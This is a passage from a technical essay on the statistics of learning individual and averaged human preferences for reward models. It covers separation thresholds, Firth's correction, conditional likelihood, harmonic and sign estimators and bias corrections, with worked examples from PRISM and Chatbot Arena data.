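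| Judgments (n) | Probability that eight weights fit coin tosses perfectly |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 19 | 24% |
| 24 | 5% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

A perfect fit to twelve judgments is therefore almost no evidence that the model has found anyone's taste.

Real tastes make separation more likely, because the true weights already fit most of the choices. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved where the threshold lies when the features follow a normal distribution and K and n grow in proportion. It depends on γ, the standard deviation of the true log-odds from one judgment to the next. Let X and Z be independent standard normal variables, let Y be 1 with probability σ(γX) and −1 otherwise, and let V = YX. The threshold is

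h(γ) = min over t of E[ max(tV − Z, 0)² ].

The probability that a finite estimate exists goes to zero if K/n is above h(γ) and to one if K/n is below it. At γ = 0 the threshold is one half, as in Cover's result. Evaluating the formula numerically for other values of γ gives the following.

| γ | How often the user picks the response with the higher reward | Judgments needed per weight | Judgments needed for K = 8 |
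|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.3 | 18 |
| 2 | 78% | 2.9 | 23 |
| 3 | 84% | 3.7 | 29 |

The more consistent a user is, the more judgments are needed for a finite estimate. PRISM's average of 19 pairs per person is too few to get one for a user with γ = 2 when the model has eight weights.

In Candès and Sur's simulations with 4,000 observations, the change from finite to infinite estimates was sharp. With eight weights it is gradual, as the coin-toss figures show, so the last column is only a rough guide. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves a similar threshold for a class of feature distributions wider than the normal and for other models of binary choice. Statisticians have also developed corrections for maximum likelihood when K is a sizeable fraction of n, but *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points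 out that they do not apply on the infinite side of the threshold, where there is no finite estimate to correct.

### What Firth's and Warm's corrections repair

David Firth proposed a correction in 1993 that keeps the estimates finite. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. This penalty tends to minus infinity as the weights grow, because a user whose choices are certain provides no information. In the example with one weight, it amounts to adding half a choice to each side. If the user picks the briefer response k times out of n, the estimate is

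ŵ = log[(k + ½)/(n − k + ½)].

For the user with a true weight of 1.39, five judgments give these possibilities:

| Briefer responses picked | Probability | Maximum likelihood | Firth's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | ∞ | 2.40 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 5% | −0.41 | −0.34 |
| 1 | 0.6% | −1.39 | −1.10 |
| 0 | 0.03% | −∞ | −2.40 |

The corrected estimates average 1.28, close to the true weight, but their standard deviation is 0.88. The correction removes most of the bias but leaves an error that is typically more than half the size of the weight. It also assigns a weight of 2.40 to every user who picks the briefer response all five times, whether their true probability of picking it on each comparison is 50%, 80% or 95%. A user with no preference about length gives five identical answers about 6% of the time, and the model then predicts the next choice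 with 92% confidence.

Thomas Warm derived the same correction in test theory, for estimating a person's ability when the difficulties of the questions are known. A developer who knows θ and wants to estimate one weight has the same problem. Maximum likelihood estimates of ability are biased outward, so they tend to overstate high ability and understate low ability. In *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, Warm (1989) proved that the corrected estimate removes the leading term of this bias but has the same variance as maximum likelihood in long tests. It also stays finite when all the answers are the same, as Partchev notes in *Bias-corrected (Warm's) estimates of ability*.

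Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, calculated the effect exactly for a test of 25 questions by enumerating all 33,554,432 possible sets of answers. The largest correction was 0.23 log-odds, for a very able person, and the standard error was about 0.5 over most of the range. The bias was below 0.1 within two log-odds of the centre of the test. Linacre found the correction effective for tests with at least seven questions, but at that length random error is the larger problem, and correcting for bias cannot reduce it to a useful size.

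Kosmidis and Firth proved that Firth's estimates are finite whenever the feature differences have full rank, meaning that they vary in all K directions. Full rank is impossible when a user has made fewer judgments than there are weights. If Ana has judged only pairs that are equally formal, her choices give no information about her weight on formality, and neither correction can supply it.

A fixed number of judgments can produce only finitely many records, so the estimates and their intervals are bounded. With five judgments, the usual 95% interval around Firth's estimate never extends beyond 5.6, so it never covers a user with a stronger taste than that. Kosmidis and Firth prove that, for any number of judgments and any nominal confidence level, the interval never covers users whose tastes are strong enough.

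Firth's correction also pulls predictions toward 50%, which may not match the population average. If nearly everyone likes brevity, a new user with one judgment probably does too, but the correction doesn't use this information.

### What low-rank structure buys

Some theorems about recommendation systems seem more encouraging. *Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) studies users who each compare a few pairs of items from a common catalogue, such as films. It assumes that the matrix of rewards, with a row for each user and a column for each item, has rank r. Each user then has r weights and each item has r features, as in the shared-feature reward model with K = r, except that the features are free parameters rather than functions of a text.

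For a fixed level of accuracy, they prove that about

r(1 + items/users)

comparisons per user are necessary and, up to logarithmic factors, sufficient. With 10,000 users, 1,000 items and rank 8, this is about nine comparisons each. If each user's row were unrelated to the others, the number would have to grow with the size of the catalogue. Shared structure lets the whole population pay for learning the item features and leaves each user with only r unknowns.

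However, the sufficient number includes the squared logarithmic factor, which is about 87 in this example, not counting constants. The theorem also assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the platform samples comparisons independently, without showing any combination of user and item too often.

Nine comparisons per user may seem to contradict the claim that n has to grow. They do not, because the theorem concerns a fixed error. Write λ for a quantity roughly proportional to the rank, which also depends on the size of the rewards. Park and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, some reward matrix makes the excess prediction loss at least a constant times

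√(λ(1 + items/users)/n),

up to a ceiling. As the number of users grows, items/users goes to zero, but the bound only falls to a constant times √(λ/n). More users improve the item features until the error from each user's own short record is all that is left. To halve that part of the bound, the platform needs four times as many judgments from each user.

The loss is also an average over all users and pairs of items, so it hardly changes if the model is badly wrong about 1% of users. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) proves similar limits on the squared error summed over the whole matrix, which also don't guarantee accuracy for any particular row.

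*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) makes a stronger assumption, that users belong to r types with identical tastes within each type. If the numbers of users and items are similar, roughly r² comparisons per user, times logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the rewards accurately for most users. The theorem allows the algorithm to misplace some users in each type, up to a fraction of one over the logarithm of the total number of users, or 11% with 10,000 users. Its constants are also far too large for planning a study. With two types, 10,000 users and 10,000 items, its condition would require about 800,000 comparisons from each user.

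Results for a shared catalogue do not apply directly to chatbots, where almost every response is new. If each judgment compares two responses that no other user sees, n judgments per user add 2n items per user, and the requirement becomes n ≥ r(1 + 2n), which no n satisfies. A reward model avoids this by computing features from the text, so what it learns from one response applies to others. It must still estimate K weights for each user from that user's n judgments.

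Recovering tastes that the shared features miss takes more judgments from each user. *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (Pal, Varshney and colleagues, 2022) analyzes linear regression in which each user has r weights on shared features plus k personal coefficients. Its guarantee requires a number of observations per user that grows with both k and r³. These observations are numerical responses, which usually carry more information than a choice between two texts.

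### Fitting a new user from five pairs

Eldagla and colleagues tested the favourable case, in which the features are fixed. They trained a model on 140 users from Community Alignment, froze the features and the average weights, and fitted only a personal deviation from those weights for each of 60 new users. With five pairs per user, accuracy on new judgments was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the average weights alone. With 10, 25 or 50 pairs, the personal fit was never more accurate than the average weights.

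Sampling error may explain the loss at five pairs, but it probably does not explain the whole result. Personal weights did not help users with at least 200 pairs either, so these features may capture few individual differences. The method can find strong tastes, however. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data and kept the number of judgments per person the same.

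*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives a language model examples of a person's past judgments instead of fitting weights. For judgments of harmlessness, one example from the right person was no better than one from somebody else (scores of 0.443 and 0.445), but with eight examples the score was 0.501 using the person's own and 0.460 using somebody else's. For helpfulness, the person's own examples had an advantage of about 0.04 with either one example or eight.

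## Can averages over users be recovered when individual rewards cannot?

Three judgments are too few to determine Ana's weights, but a developer who only wants the average reward of a response over all users doesn't need to know her weights. If each user's estimate were unbiased, meaning right on average, the errors would average out as the number of users grew, however noisy the estimates were. But no estimate of a log-odds from a few judgments is exactly unbiased, so part of each user's error can remain in the average.

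### What one judgment per user reveals

Let L be the difference in reward between responses A and B for one user, in log-odds. Suppose that 70% of users have L = −1, a mild preference for B, and 30% have L = +3, a strong preference for A. The average difference is

E[L] = 0.7 · (−1) + 0.3 · 3 = +0.2,

so A has the higher average reward. Users in the first group pick A with probability 27%, and users in the second with probability 95%. If everyone judges the pair once, the share of judgments in favour of A converges to

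E[σ(L)] = 0.7 · 0.269 + 0.3 · 0.953 = 0.474.

A pooled Bradley-Terry model converts this share into a reward difference of log(0.474/0.526), or −0.10, so it ranks B first. Adding users estimates the share more precisely but does not correct the ranking.

The error comes from the flat ends of the logistic function. If the minority's preference were ten times as strong, with L = +30, the average difference would rise to 8.3, but A's share would only rise to 49%. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a mirror image of this example and a more general result. When the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a pooled fit recovers the direction of a weighted average of the users' tastes, with each user weighted in proportion to the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), so the users with the clearest preferences count least.

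A population in which everyone has L = −0.10 would produce the same data, although its true ranking is the opposite.

With more than two responses, the pooled ranking also depends on which responses the developer sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the ranking follows the Borda count, the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. In one of the paper's examples, two equally common types of user assign rewards of 6 and 3 to the first response, 1 and 9 to the second, and 4 and 4 to the third. The second has the highest average, 5. Even with unlimited data, a pooled fit ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but below the first when the third makes up 4%.

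Even if the average reward can be recovered, it may not be the right target. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum of the users' rewards (plus a constant) is the only kind of aggregate whose ranking is the same for every set of rewards that fits the choices, and they consider equal weights the natural choice. But log-odds measure how consistently a person chooses, so a careful reader with a mild preference could have a larger L than a hurried reader who cares a great deal, and the average would then give more weight to the careful reader's preference.

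### How much average reward can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that one judgment per user is not enough in general, and calculate the cost. In their model every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of a choice are the difference in rewards times a constant, written κ here. A larger κ means more predictable choices. They define the distortion of a method as the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward that the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. With one judgment per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

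(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

This is 1.08 for κ = 1, 1.66 for κ = 3 and 2.53 for κ = 5.

The proof constructs a population whose judgments are evenly split on every pair of responses. For example, suppose κ = 5 and about 20% of users give one special response a reward of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 80% give the special response 0 and each of the others 0.1. The special response then has an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, a ratio of about 2.5. But it wins only half of its comparisons, because the majority's weak preference against it offsets the minority's strong preference for it. All other pairs are evenly split too. The data would look the same whichever response was special, so no method can identify it more often than by guessing.

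Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion of a method called Nash learning from human feedback never exceeds the bound above. This method trains the model toward a mix of responses that no other mix beats in more than half of judgments. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse, with a distortion of at least about κ when κ is large. Its distortion can grow exponentially with κ when training must also keep the model close to its starting point, as developers usually require.

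Collecting more judgments from each user does not help if the method only counts wins. The same lower bound applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every alternative, including both methods above. To do better, a method has to use how each person's answers are correlated with one another.

### Asking the same user again

Suppose each user in the 70/30 population judges the pair twice, with independent answers. Two different users then disagree 49.9% of the time, while the same user gives two different answers 30.2% of the time. If everyone had L = −0.10, both rates would be 49.9%. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the gap between the two rates is half the variance of 2p − 1 across users, where p is a user's probability of picking A. A second answer from each user therefore distinguishes these two populations, but it does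 not determine E[L] in general.

Aiyer and Shao work out how many judgments are enough to rank language models by average reward. They call one user with one task a context. In each sampled context, a platform picks two models and collects d judgments of that pair. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, κ is known, and tastes can vary across users and tasks in any way. The repetition budget is the smallest d for which some finite number of contexts is enough to rank the models correctly, with high probability, in every population where the average rewards of any two models differ by at least Δ.

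An obvious method is to estimate the reward difference in each context by maximum likelihood, keep the estimate between −1 and 1, where the truth must lie, and average over contexts. If the true difference is 1, this limit creates bias because random error can push the estimate down but not up. The share of wins in d judgments has a random error of order 1/√d, so the estimate is too low on average by a similar amount. If the true difference is −1/2, the errors in the two directions nearly cancel and the bias is only of order 1/d.

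Suppose slightly more than a third of users have a difference of 1 and the rest have −1/2. The true average is just above zero, but the downward bias in the first group can make the estimated average negative. Aiyer and Shao prove that avoiding this requires on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, so halving the gap Δ quadruples the number needed. More contexts cannot make up for too few repeats, because the estimated average converges to a number with the wrong sign.

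### Harmonic numbers in place of logarithms

Without the limit, the maximum likelihood estimate of L is log(W/(d − W)), where W is the number of judgments that the first response wins. Aiyer and Shao replace it with

H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

With eight judgments, the two compare as follows.

| Wins out of 8 | Log-odds estimate | Harmonic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
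| 5 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 8 | ∞ | 2.72 |

The harmonic estimate is finite and closer to zero, but its real advantage is that its average has a simple form. The log-odds of a probability p can be written as an infinite series:

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

The probability that the first response wins k independent judgments in a row is p^k. A record of d judgments therefore gives an unbiased estimate of each of the first d terms. The estimate of the kth term is +1/k if the first response wins the first k judgments, −1/k if it loses them all, and 0 otherwise. The order of the answers carries no information about p, so this score can be averaged over all possible orders of the same W wins. The averaged scores sum to exactly H_W − H_(d−W).

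The average of the harmonic estimate therefore equals the sum of the first d terms of the series, and its bias is the sum of the remaining terms. Since rewards are bounded, p and 1 − p are at most σ(κ), so the remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows. With on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, the bias is small compared with the gap.

Applied to the 70/30 population, the formula gives these averages:

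| Repeats (d) | Users with L = −1 | Users with L = +3 | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.46 | 0.91 | −0.052 |
| 3 | −0.82 | 1.65 | −0.078 |
| 7 | −0.97 | 2.23 | −0.008 |
| 8 | −0.98 | 2.32 | +0.010 |
| 20 | −1.00 | 2.78 | +0.134 |
| 50 | −1.00 | 2.97 | +0.192 |
| True value | −1 | 3 | +0.2 |

The average has the wrong sign with seven or fewer repeats and the right sign with eight or more. It gets worse at first because early repeats correct the estimates of the majority's mild preferences faster than those of the minority's strong preferences.

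With eight repeats, the average at d = 8 is 0.010 and the standard deviation of the estimates across users is about 1.7, so it would take about 116,000 users, and more than 900,000 judgments, for the average to exceed two standard errors. With 20 repeats, roughly 750 users and about 15,000 judgments would be enough.

Strong tastes also raise the number of repeats guaranteed to be enough. For an average difference of 0.2 in log-odds, the condition in Aiyer and Shao's proof gives 19 repeats if every user's log-odds are between −1 and 1, and 153 if they can range from −3 to 3. The condition covers even the worst-case population, so the 70/30 example needs far fewer repeats than it gives.

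### Why no method can avoid repeats

Aiyer and Shao prove that any method needs on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats. For a user with probability p, a particular sequence of d answers with W wins has probability p^W (1 − p)^(d−W), which is a polynomial in p of degree d. Even with unlimited users, the data therefore determine only the averages of p, p², …, p^d. The log-odds function is not a polynomial, so two populations can have the same values for all these averages and still have opposite values of E[L].

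The proof shows how far apart the average reward differences of such populations can be. With κ = 1 and one or two repeats, two populations can produce identical data even though one has an average reward difference of at least 0.0098 and the other has one of at most −0.0098. With three or four repeats, the guaranteed distance from zero falls to 0.00035. Some ambiguity remains at any fixed d, but it shrinks so quickly that a few more repeats resolve much smaller gaps.

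This bound applies to the largest number of repeats in any context. Aiyer and Shao use a randomized method to show that the average number can stay constant. For each context, the platform collects a random, usually small, number of judgments and estimates only the terms of the series that those judgments allow. It then divides each term by the probability of collecting enough judgments to estimate it. This gives more weight to the rare long records, which compensates for the contexts that stopped early. The method has the same bias as the harmonic estimator with d equal to the largest number of judgments allowed.

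Setting that maximum requires guessing Δ. A version without a maximum is exactly unbiased and needs no guess, but it occasionally requires one user to judge the same pair very many times.

### Results in simulations

Aiyer and Shao compared the methods on five models with κ = 1. They also tested a calibrated version of maximum likelihood, which replaces each possible estimate with a number from a table. The numbers are chosen so that their average is nearly right at every true difference. For each method, they calculated the first d on a grid of values at which the method ranks the models correctly given unlimited contexts.

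In a strongly divided synthetic population, the results depended on the gap in average reward:

| Gap (Δ) | Plain average | Calibrated | Harmonic | Randomized, mean number used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 2.2 |

The researchers also built a more realistic population from about 140,000 Arena votes. They sorted the prompts into 30 clusters, fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each, and rescaled the scores so that language models adjacent in the ranking differed by 0.005 in average reward. When the clusters were weighted by their actual frequency, the plain average gave the right ranking from a single judgment per context. It failed only after the researchers changed the weights to make the problem hard for it, and it then needed 96 repeats, compared with 4 for the harmonic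 estimator.

That is some evidence that one judgment per context often ranks models correctly. But the problem is probably worse than this evidence suggests, because fitting one model to each cluster averages out the differences between people who ask similar things.

In the hard version of the Arena population, the number of contexts also mattered. The table shows how often each method found the full ranking in 4,000 simulations with at most 32 judgments per context.

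| Contexts | Plain average | Calibrated | Harmonic | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% | 14% | 60% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 83% | 99.95% | 64% |
| 10,000,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 99.98% |

The randomized method's result in the first row is weak, but the method uses only about 2.3 judgments per context. With a million contexts, it found the ranking 64% of the time from about 2.3 million judgments, while the harmonic estimator needed 3.2 million to reach 60%. The better choice depends on whether it costs more to recruit new users or to collect repeated answers from the same users.

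### Are repeated answers independent?

All these guarantees assume that, for a given user, task and pair, the d answers are independent draws with the same probability. That is doubtful, because someone who sees the same two letters again a minute later will probably remember which one they picked.

In the extreme case where every user repeats their first answer, W is always 0 or d, and the harmonic estimate is H_d or −H_d. In the 70/30 population its average is −0.052 · H_d, which is −0.14 at d = 8 and −0.19 at d = 20. The sign is wrong for every d, and the error grows with d. The average at d = 8 is still negative if only 7% of users in each group repeat their first answer and everyone else answers independently.

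The repeated answers alone cannot reveal this kind of copying, because a user who remembers an arbitrary first choice produces the same record as a user who is certain. Saravanan and colleagues' method would classify all the noise in these remembered choices as stable disagreement between people.

Researchers make different assumptions about whether a user's repeated answers to the same question are independent. Gölz and colleagues explicitly allow them to be perfectly correlated. Aouad and colleagues attach a single random term to each combination of user and response, so on a literal reading a user would always answer the same question the same way. Their method doesn't depend on this because it never asks a user the same question twice. Aiyer and Shao need the answers to be independent, as do Saravanan and colleagues, and both groups simulated the repeated answers instead of collecting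 them from people.

A platform could avoid memory effects by showing new responses or new prompts each time, but then L changes between judgments. If a user had L = −1 on 70% of prompts and L = +3 on the rest, one judgment on each of a thousand prompts would favour the wrong model, for the same reason as before. Waiting a few weeks before repeating a question might help, but the user's taste could change in the meantime, and few visitors to a site like Chatbot Arena would stay that long.

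### The sign estimator

Another approach, taken by Aouad and colleagues, keeps one judgment per user and assumes that tastes in the population are symmetric around their average, so that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal deviation in the other. The normal distributions that economists often use for tastes are symmetric in this way. Under this assumption, when two responses are compared, the one with the higher average reward wins more than half the time. If their averages were equal, the deviations would balance and each would win half the time, and raising one response's average can only raise its share of wins.

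For a single pair, the pooled fit then gets the ranking right too. It can still fail when one reward function has to fit many pairs, because it is fitted to the size of every majority, and no single Bradley-Terry model can match them all. The sign estimator instead chooses the reward function that ranks responses in agreement with the most judgments, regardless of how large the reward differences are.

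Aouad and colleagues prove that, for rewards linear in the features, this method recovers the direction of the average weights but not their size. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of judgments, so halving the error takes about eight times as many judgments. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, and they use a smooth approximation in practice.

The method was tested on 200 simulated people. For each one, GPT-4o-mini received a summary of a real person's survey answers and estimated how likely that person would be to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. Weights fitted to these probabilities served as the persona's true weights. With 200,000 simulated judgments, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° for the pooled fit and 41° for the sign estimator. The pooled fit disagreed with the true average on 12–13% of pairs, and the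 sign estimator on about 8%. Symmetry was not imposed on these personas, so the method tolerates some departure from it.

Aouad and colleagues also compared the sign estimator with a mixture model, which sorts users into groups and fits a reward model to each. Each simulated user judged five pairs. The mixture model did better than pooling when it used two groups, but its performance worsened with three and five. The sign estimator beat all of these, although it ignored who had made which judgment. They suggest that splitting the users increased the random error, or that the fitting algorithm settled on a poor solution. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback and reports more accurate predictions there too. But real datasets do not contain the true average rewards, so predicting choices well is only indirect evidence of recovering them.

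The 70/30 population is not symmetric, because one group lies 1.2 below the average and the other 2.8 above it. Most judgments favour B, so the sign estimator also ranks B first. The estimator is most likely to fail when a small group has much stronger preferences than everyone else.

### Varying the question

The impossibility result of Gölz and colleagues allows any rewards. If rewards are instead linear in known features, the answers to different questions are related, which can make the average recoverable from one judgment per user. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, so for pairs that differ only slightly, the average probability reflects the average reward difference. If A and B differed by 40% as much in every feature, the two groups would have L = −0.4 and L = +1.2, and A would win 51% of judgments. Aouad and colleagues therefore require the data to include small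 feature differences, and describe this as the weakest condition known to identify the average weights.

The spread of tastes is harder to recover than the average. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the users have some list of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Every pair splits 50/50, as it would if all users were indifferent. The average weights are zero in both cases, but the two populations cannot be distinguished from only one choice between two responses per user.

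A choice among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose the only feature is length, and a short, a medium and a long response score −1, 0 and 1. Half the users put a weight of 3 on length and half put −3. If users pick each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, 48% pick the short response, 48% the long one and 5% the medium one. In an indifferent population, each response would get a third. Chidambaram and colleagues use an econometric theorem by Fox and co-authors to show that, with linear rewards and enough variation in the features, one such choice per user determines the whole distribution of weights as the number of users grows.

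This may still take far more data than a platform has. Aouad and colleagues note that general methods for estimating such distributions typically converge more slowly as the number of features rises.

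## Which estimators remove the bias from the shared parameters?

A shared parameter can sometimes be estimated without knowing users' tastes, unlike an average over users, which depends on everyone's tastes, including strong ones that short records measure badly. In the letter example, a user who picks exactly one of the two formal letters picks the clearer one with probability σ(β), whatever their taste for formality. Maximum likelihood gave an estimate of twice β because it also estimated each user's taste.

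Methods that make the user parameters cancel can work with only two judgments per user, but they apply to few models. The alternative is to estimate the user parameters and correct the bias this creates, which works for many more models but requires more judgments from each user.

### Conditional likelihood

*Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) credits the first approach to Andersen (1970) and its extension to Chamberlain (1980). Suppose the log-odds that user u picks the formal response in judgment i are α_u + βx_ui. Let y_i be 1 if the user picks it and 0 otherwise, and let k be the number of times they do. The probability of the whole record is then proportional to

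e^(α_u·k) · e^(β·Σ x_ui y_i).

Every record with the same total k has the same first factor. Among the records with that total, the probability of the one that occurred is therefore

e^(β·Σ x_ui y_i) / Σ_d e^(β·Σ x_ui d_i),

where the outer sum in the denominator runs over all records d with k formal choices. The user's taste α_u no longer appears. The conditional likelihood is the product of these probabilities over users, and the estimate is the β that maximizes it.

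With two judgments, a user with a total of 0 or 2 has only one possible record, which has conditional probability 1. A user with a total of 1 contributes σ(β) or σ(−β), so the log-likelihood is

M₊ log σ(β) + M₋ log σ(−β).

This counts each switching user once, whereas the fixed-effects fit counted them twice. With the earlier counts of 365,500 and 134,500, the estimate is log(365,500/134,500), or 1.0, the true value. The confidence interval is also right. For 10,000 users, it runs from about 0.94 to 1.06, compared with 1.91 to 2.09 for the fixed-effects fit.

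The estimate is consistent as U grows for any fixed n of at least 2. A user who always gives the same answer contributes nothing, and longer records only make such users less common. For the earlier user who picked one side 80% of the time, the chance of giving the same answer every time falls from 68% with two judgments to 33% with five and 1% with twenty. In the letter example with α_u = 0, half the users drop out, and the rest provide half the information about β that would be available if everyone's taste were known. The denominator also has more terms as n grows. For a user with ten formal choices out of twenty, it sums over 184,756 possible records, although a simple recursion can compute the sum without listing them.

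The method also discards all information about individual tastes, so it estimates β but no α_u and gives no reward function for any user. Fernández-Val and Weidner point out that it rules out estimating average effects over users too, but they still recommend an estimator that is consistent at fixed n whenever one exists. A developer could estimate each α_u afterwards with β held fixed, but would still face the difficulties of estimating one user's taste from a few judgments.

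The cancellation depends on the logistic function. With a probit model, no total or other summary of the record would remove α_u and leave β.

### Random pairing

*Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (Yang and Ma, 2024) uses the same cancellation in a way that works better on large, sparse datasets. Each person taking a test answers a few of its many questions. The algorithm randomly splits each person's answers into disjoint pairs and keeps only the pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Each of these pairs becomes a comparison between two questions, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to all the comparisons estimates the questions' difficulties.

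In the notation of the letters, take two judgments i and j in which the user picked the formal response exactly once. The probability that it was in judgment i is

σ(β(x_ui − x_uj)),

which again does not involve α_u. Because each answer appears in at most one pair, the comparisons are also independent of one another. An older method, pseudo-likelihood, uses every possible pair, so the same answer enters several comparisons and the usual formulas for the error no longer apply.

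With two judgments per user, random pairing and conditional likelihood are identical. With five, random pairing forms two pairs and leaves out one judgment. With twenty, it uses 10 of the 190 possible pairs. To recover some of the lost information, Yang and Ma repeat the procedure with different random splits and average the estimates. They simulated 10,000 people who each answered about five of 50 questions. After enough splits, the largest error in any question's estimated difficulty was the same as with pseudo-likelihood or slightly smaller.

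Their main theorem bounds that largest error. If each of U people answers each question with probability p, then with high probability the error is at most a constant times

√(log U / (Up)).

Here Up is the average number of people who answer a question. The bound shrinks as more people join, even if each answers only two questions on average, the minimum the theorem allows. No estimator can improve on this bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors. For joint maximum likelihood, the corresponding bound on the squared error was proportional to (log U)/n, which shrinks only if people answer more questions.

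However, the theorem is a poor guide to how many people a study needs. It also requires Up to exceed a constant times κ₁⁴κ₂⁵(log U)³, where κ₁ is the exponential of the largest gap between two difficulties and κ₂ is the exponential of the largest gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Even if neither gap exceeds 2 log-odds, κ₁⁴κ₂⁵ can be e¹⁸, or about 66 million. The simulations worked with far fewer people than that.

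For preference data, random pairing seems best suited to ratings of individual responses. Suppose users mark each response as good or bad, agree on what makes a response good, and differ only in how strict they are. Pairing a response that a user marked good with one that the same user marked bad removes the effect of strictness. The pairs form a standard dataset for training a reward model, and the shared reward can be a neural network of any size.

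### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

When the user parameters do not cancel, one can still exploit the fact that the leading part of the bias is B/n. An analytic correction estimates B from the fitted model and computes

θ̂₁ = θ̂ − B̂/n.

Arellano and Hahn express B as a ratio. The numerator is the average over users of b_u, where b_u/n is the amount by which errors in the user's estimated parameter shift the slope of the log-likelihood. The denominator is the average of I_u, the information about θ that is left after estimating the user's parameter. For binary choices with one taste per user, their general formulas reduce to

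b_u = Σ (x_ui − x̄_u) v_i (2p_i − 1) / (2 Σ v_i)

I_u = (1/n) Σ (x_ui − x̄_u)² v_i,

where p_i is the fitted probability of choice i, v_i = p_i(1 − p_i), and x̄_u is the average of x_ui weighted by v_i.

For Neyman and Scott's variance, B = −s², so the correction adds the estimated variance divided by n, which multiplies the estimate by (n + 1)/n. This moves the estimate's limit from (1 − 1/n) to (1 − 1/n²) times the true variance. Recomputing B̂ from the corrected estimate gives a second correction, and each further round divides the remaining error by n.

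| Judgments (n) | Maximum likelihood | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |

The entries are limits as U grows, expressed as multiples of the true variance. Here, repeating the correction indefinitely gives the true value for every n, but Arellano and Hahn note that iteration does not, in general, improve the order of the remaining bias.

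The correction works less well in the letter example, where the formulas for b_u and I_u at n = 2 give B̂ = 2 sinh(β̂/2). Since β̂ converges to 2β, the corrected estimate converges to 2β − sinh(β). For β = 1 this is 0.82, much closer to the truth than the uncorrected limit of 2. But for β = 2 it is 0.37, and for β = 2.5 it is −1.05, which has the wrong sign. The correction is too large because B̂ is computed from a coefficient twice as large as it should be and grows exponentially with that coefficient. Iterating to convergence is safer here, with limits of 1.30 for β = 1 and 2.94 for β = 2.5.

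### Correcting the likelihood

One can also correct the log-likelihood before maximizing it. Fitting a user's parameter to that user's own judgments always raises the log-likelihood above its value at the true parameter. This biases the estimate of θ because the size of the increase depends on the candidate value of θ. In Neyman and Scott's example, the average increase per user is s²/(2v), where s² is the true variance and v is the candidate variance. The increase is 1/2 when v equals s² and 1 when v is half of s², which biases the variance estimate downward.

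Arellano and Hahn describe two ways to estimate the increase and subtract it. The first estimate is half the ratio of the average squared slope of the user's log-likelihood to its curvature, and in this example it has the same effect as one analytic correction. The second is half the logarithm of that ratio, and it gives exactly the right variance for every n of at least 2. One can get a corrected score equation by setting the slope of a corrected likelihood to zero, or derive one directly.

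After any of these corrections, the remaining bias is usually of order 1/n². The standard error is of order 1/√(Un), so the ratio of bias to standard error is of order √(U/n³). Hahn and Newey (2004), in *Jackknife and Analytical Bias Reduction for Nonlinear Panel Models*, proved that confidence intervals based on the analytic correction are valid if n grows faster than the cube root of U. Leaving out constants that depend on the model, a correction reduces the ratio from 8.6 to 0.45 for the PRISM preference pairs, but only from 365 to 99 for the August 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena.

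### The jackknife

A jackknife estimates the bias by refitting the model to less data per user. Leaving out half of each user's judgments should double a bias of B/n, so the difference between the two fits is an estimate of the bias. Dhaene and Jochmans, in *Split-Panel Jackknife Estimation of Fixed-Effect Models*, fit the model to all the data, to the first half of each user's record and to the second half, and then compute

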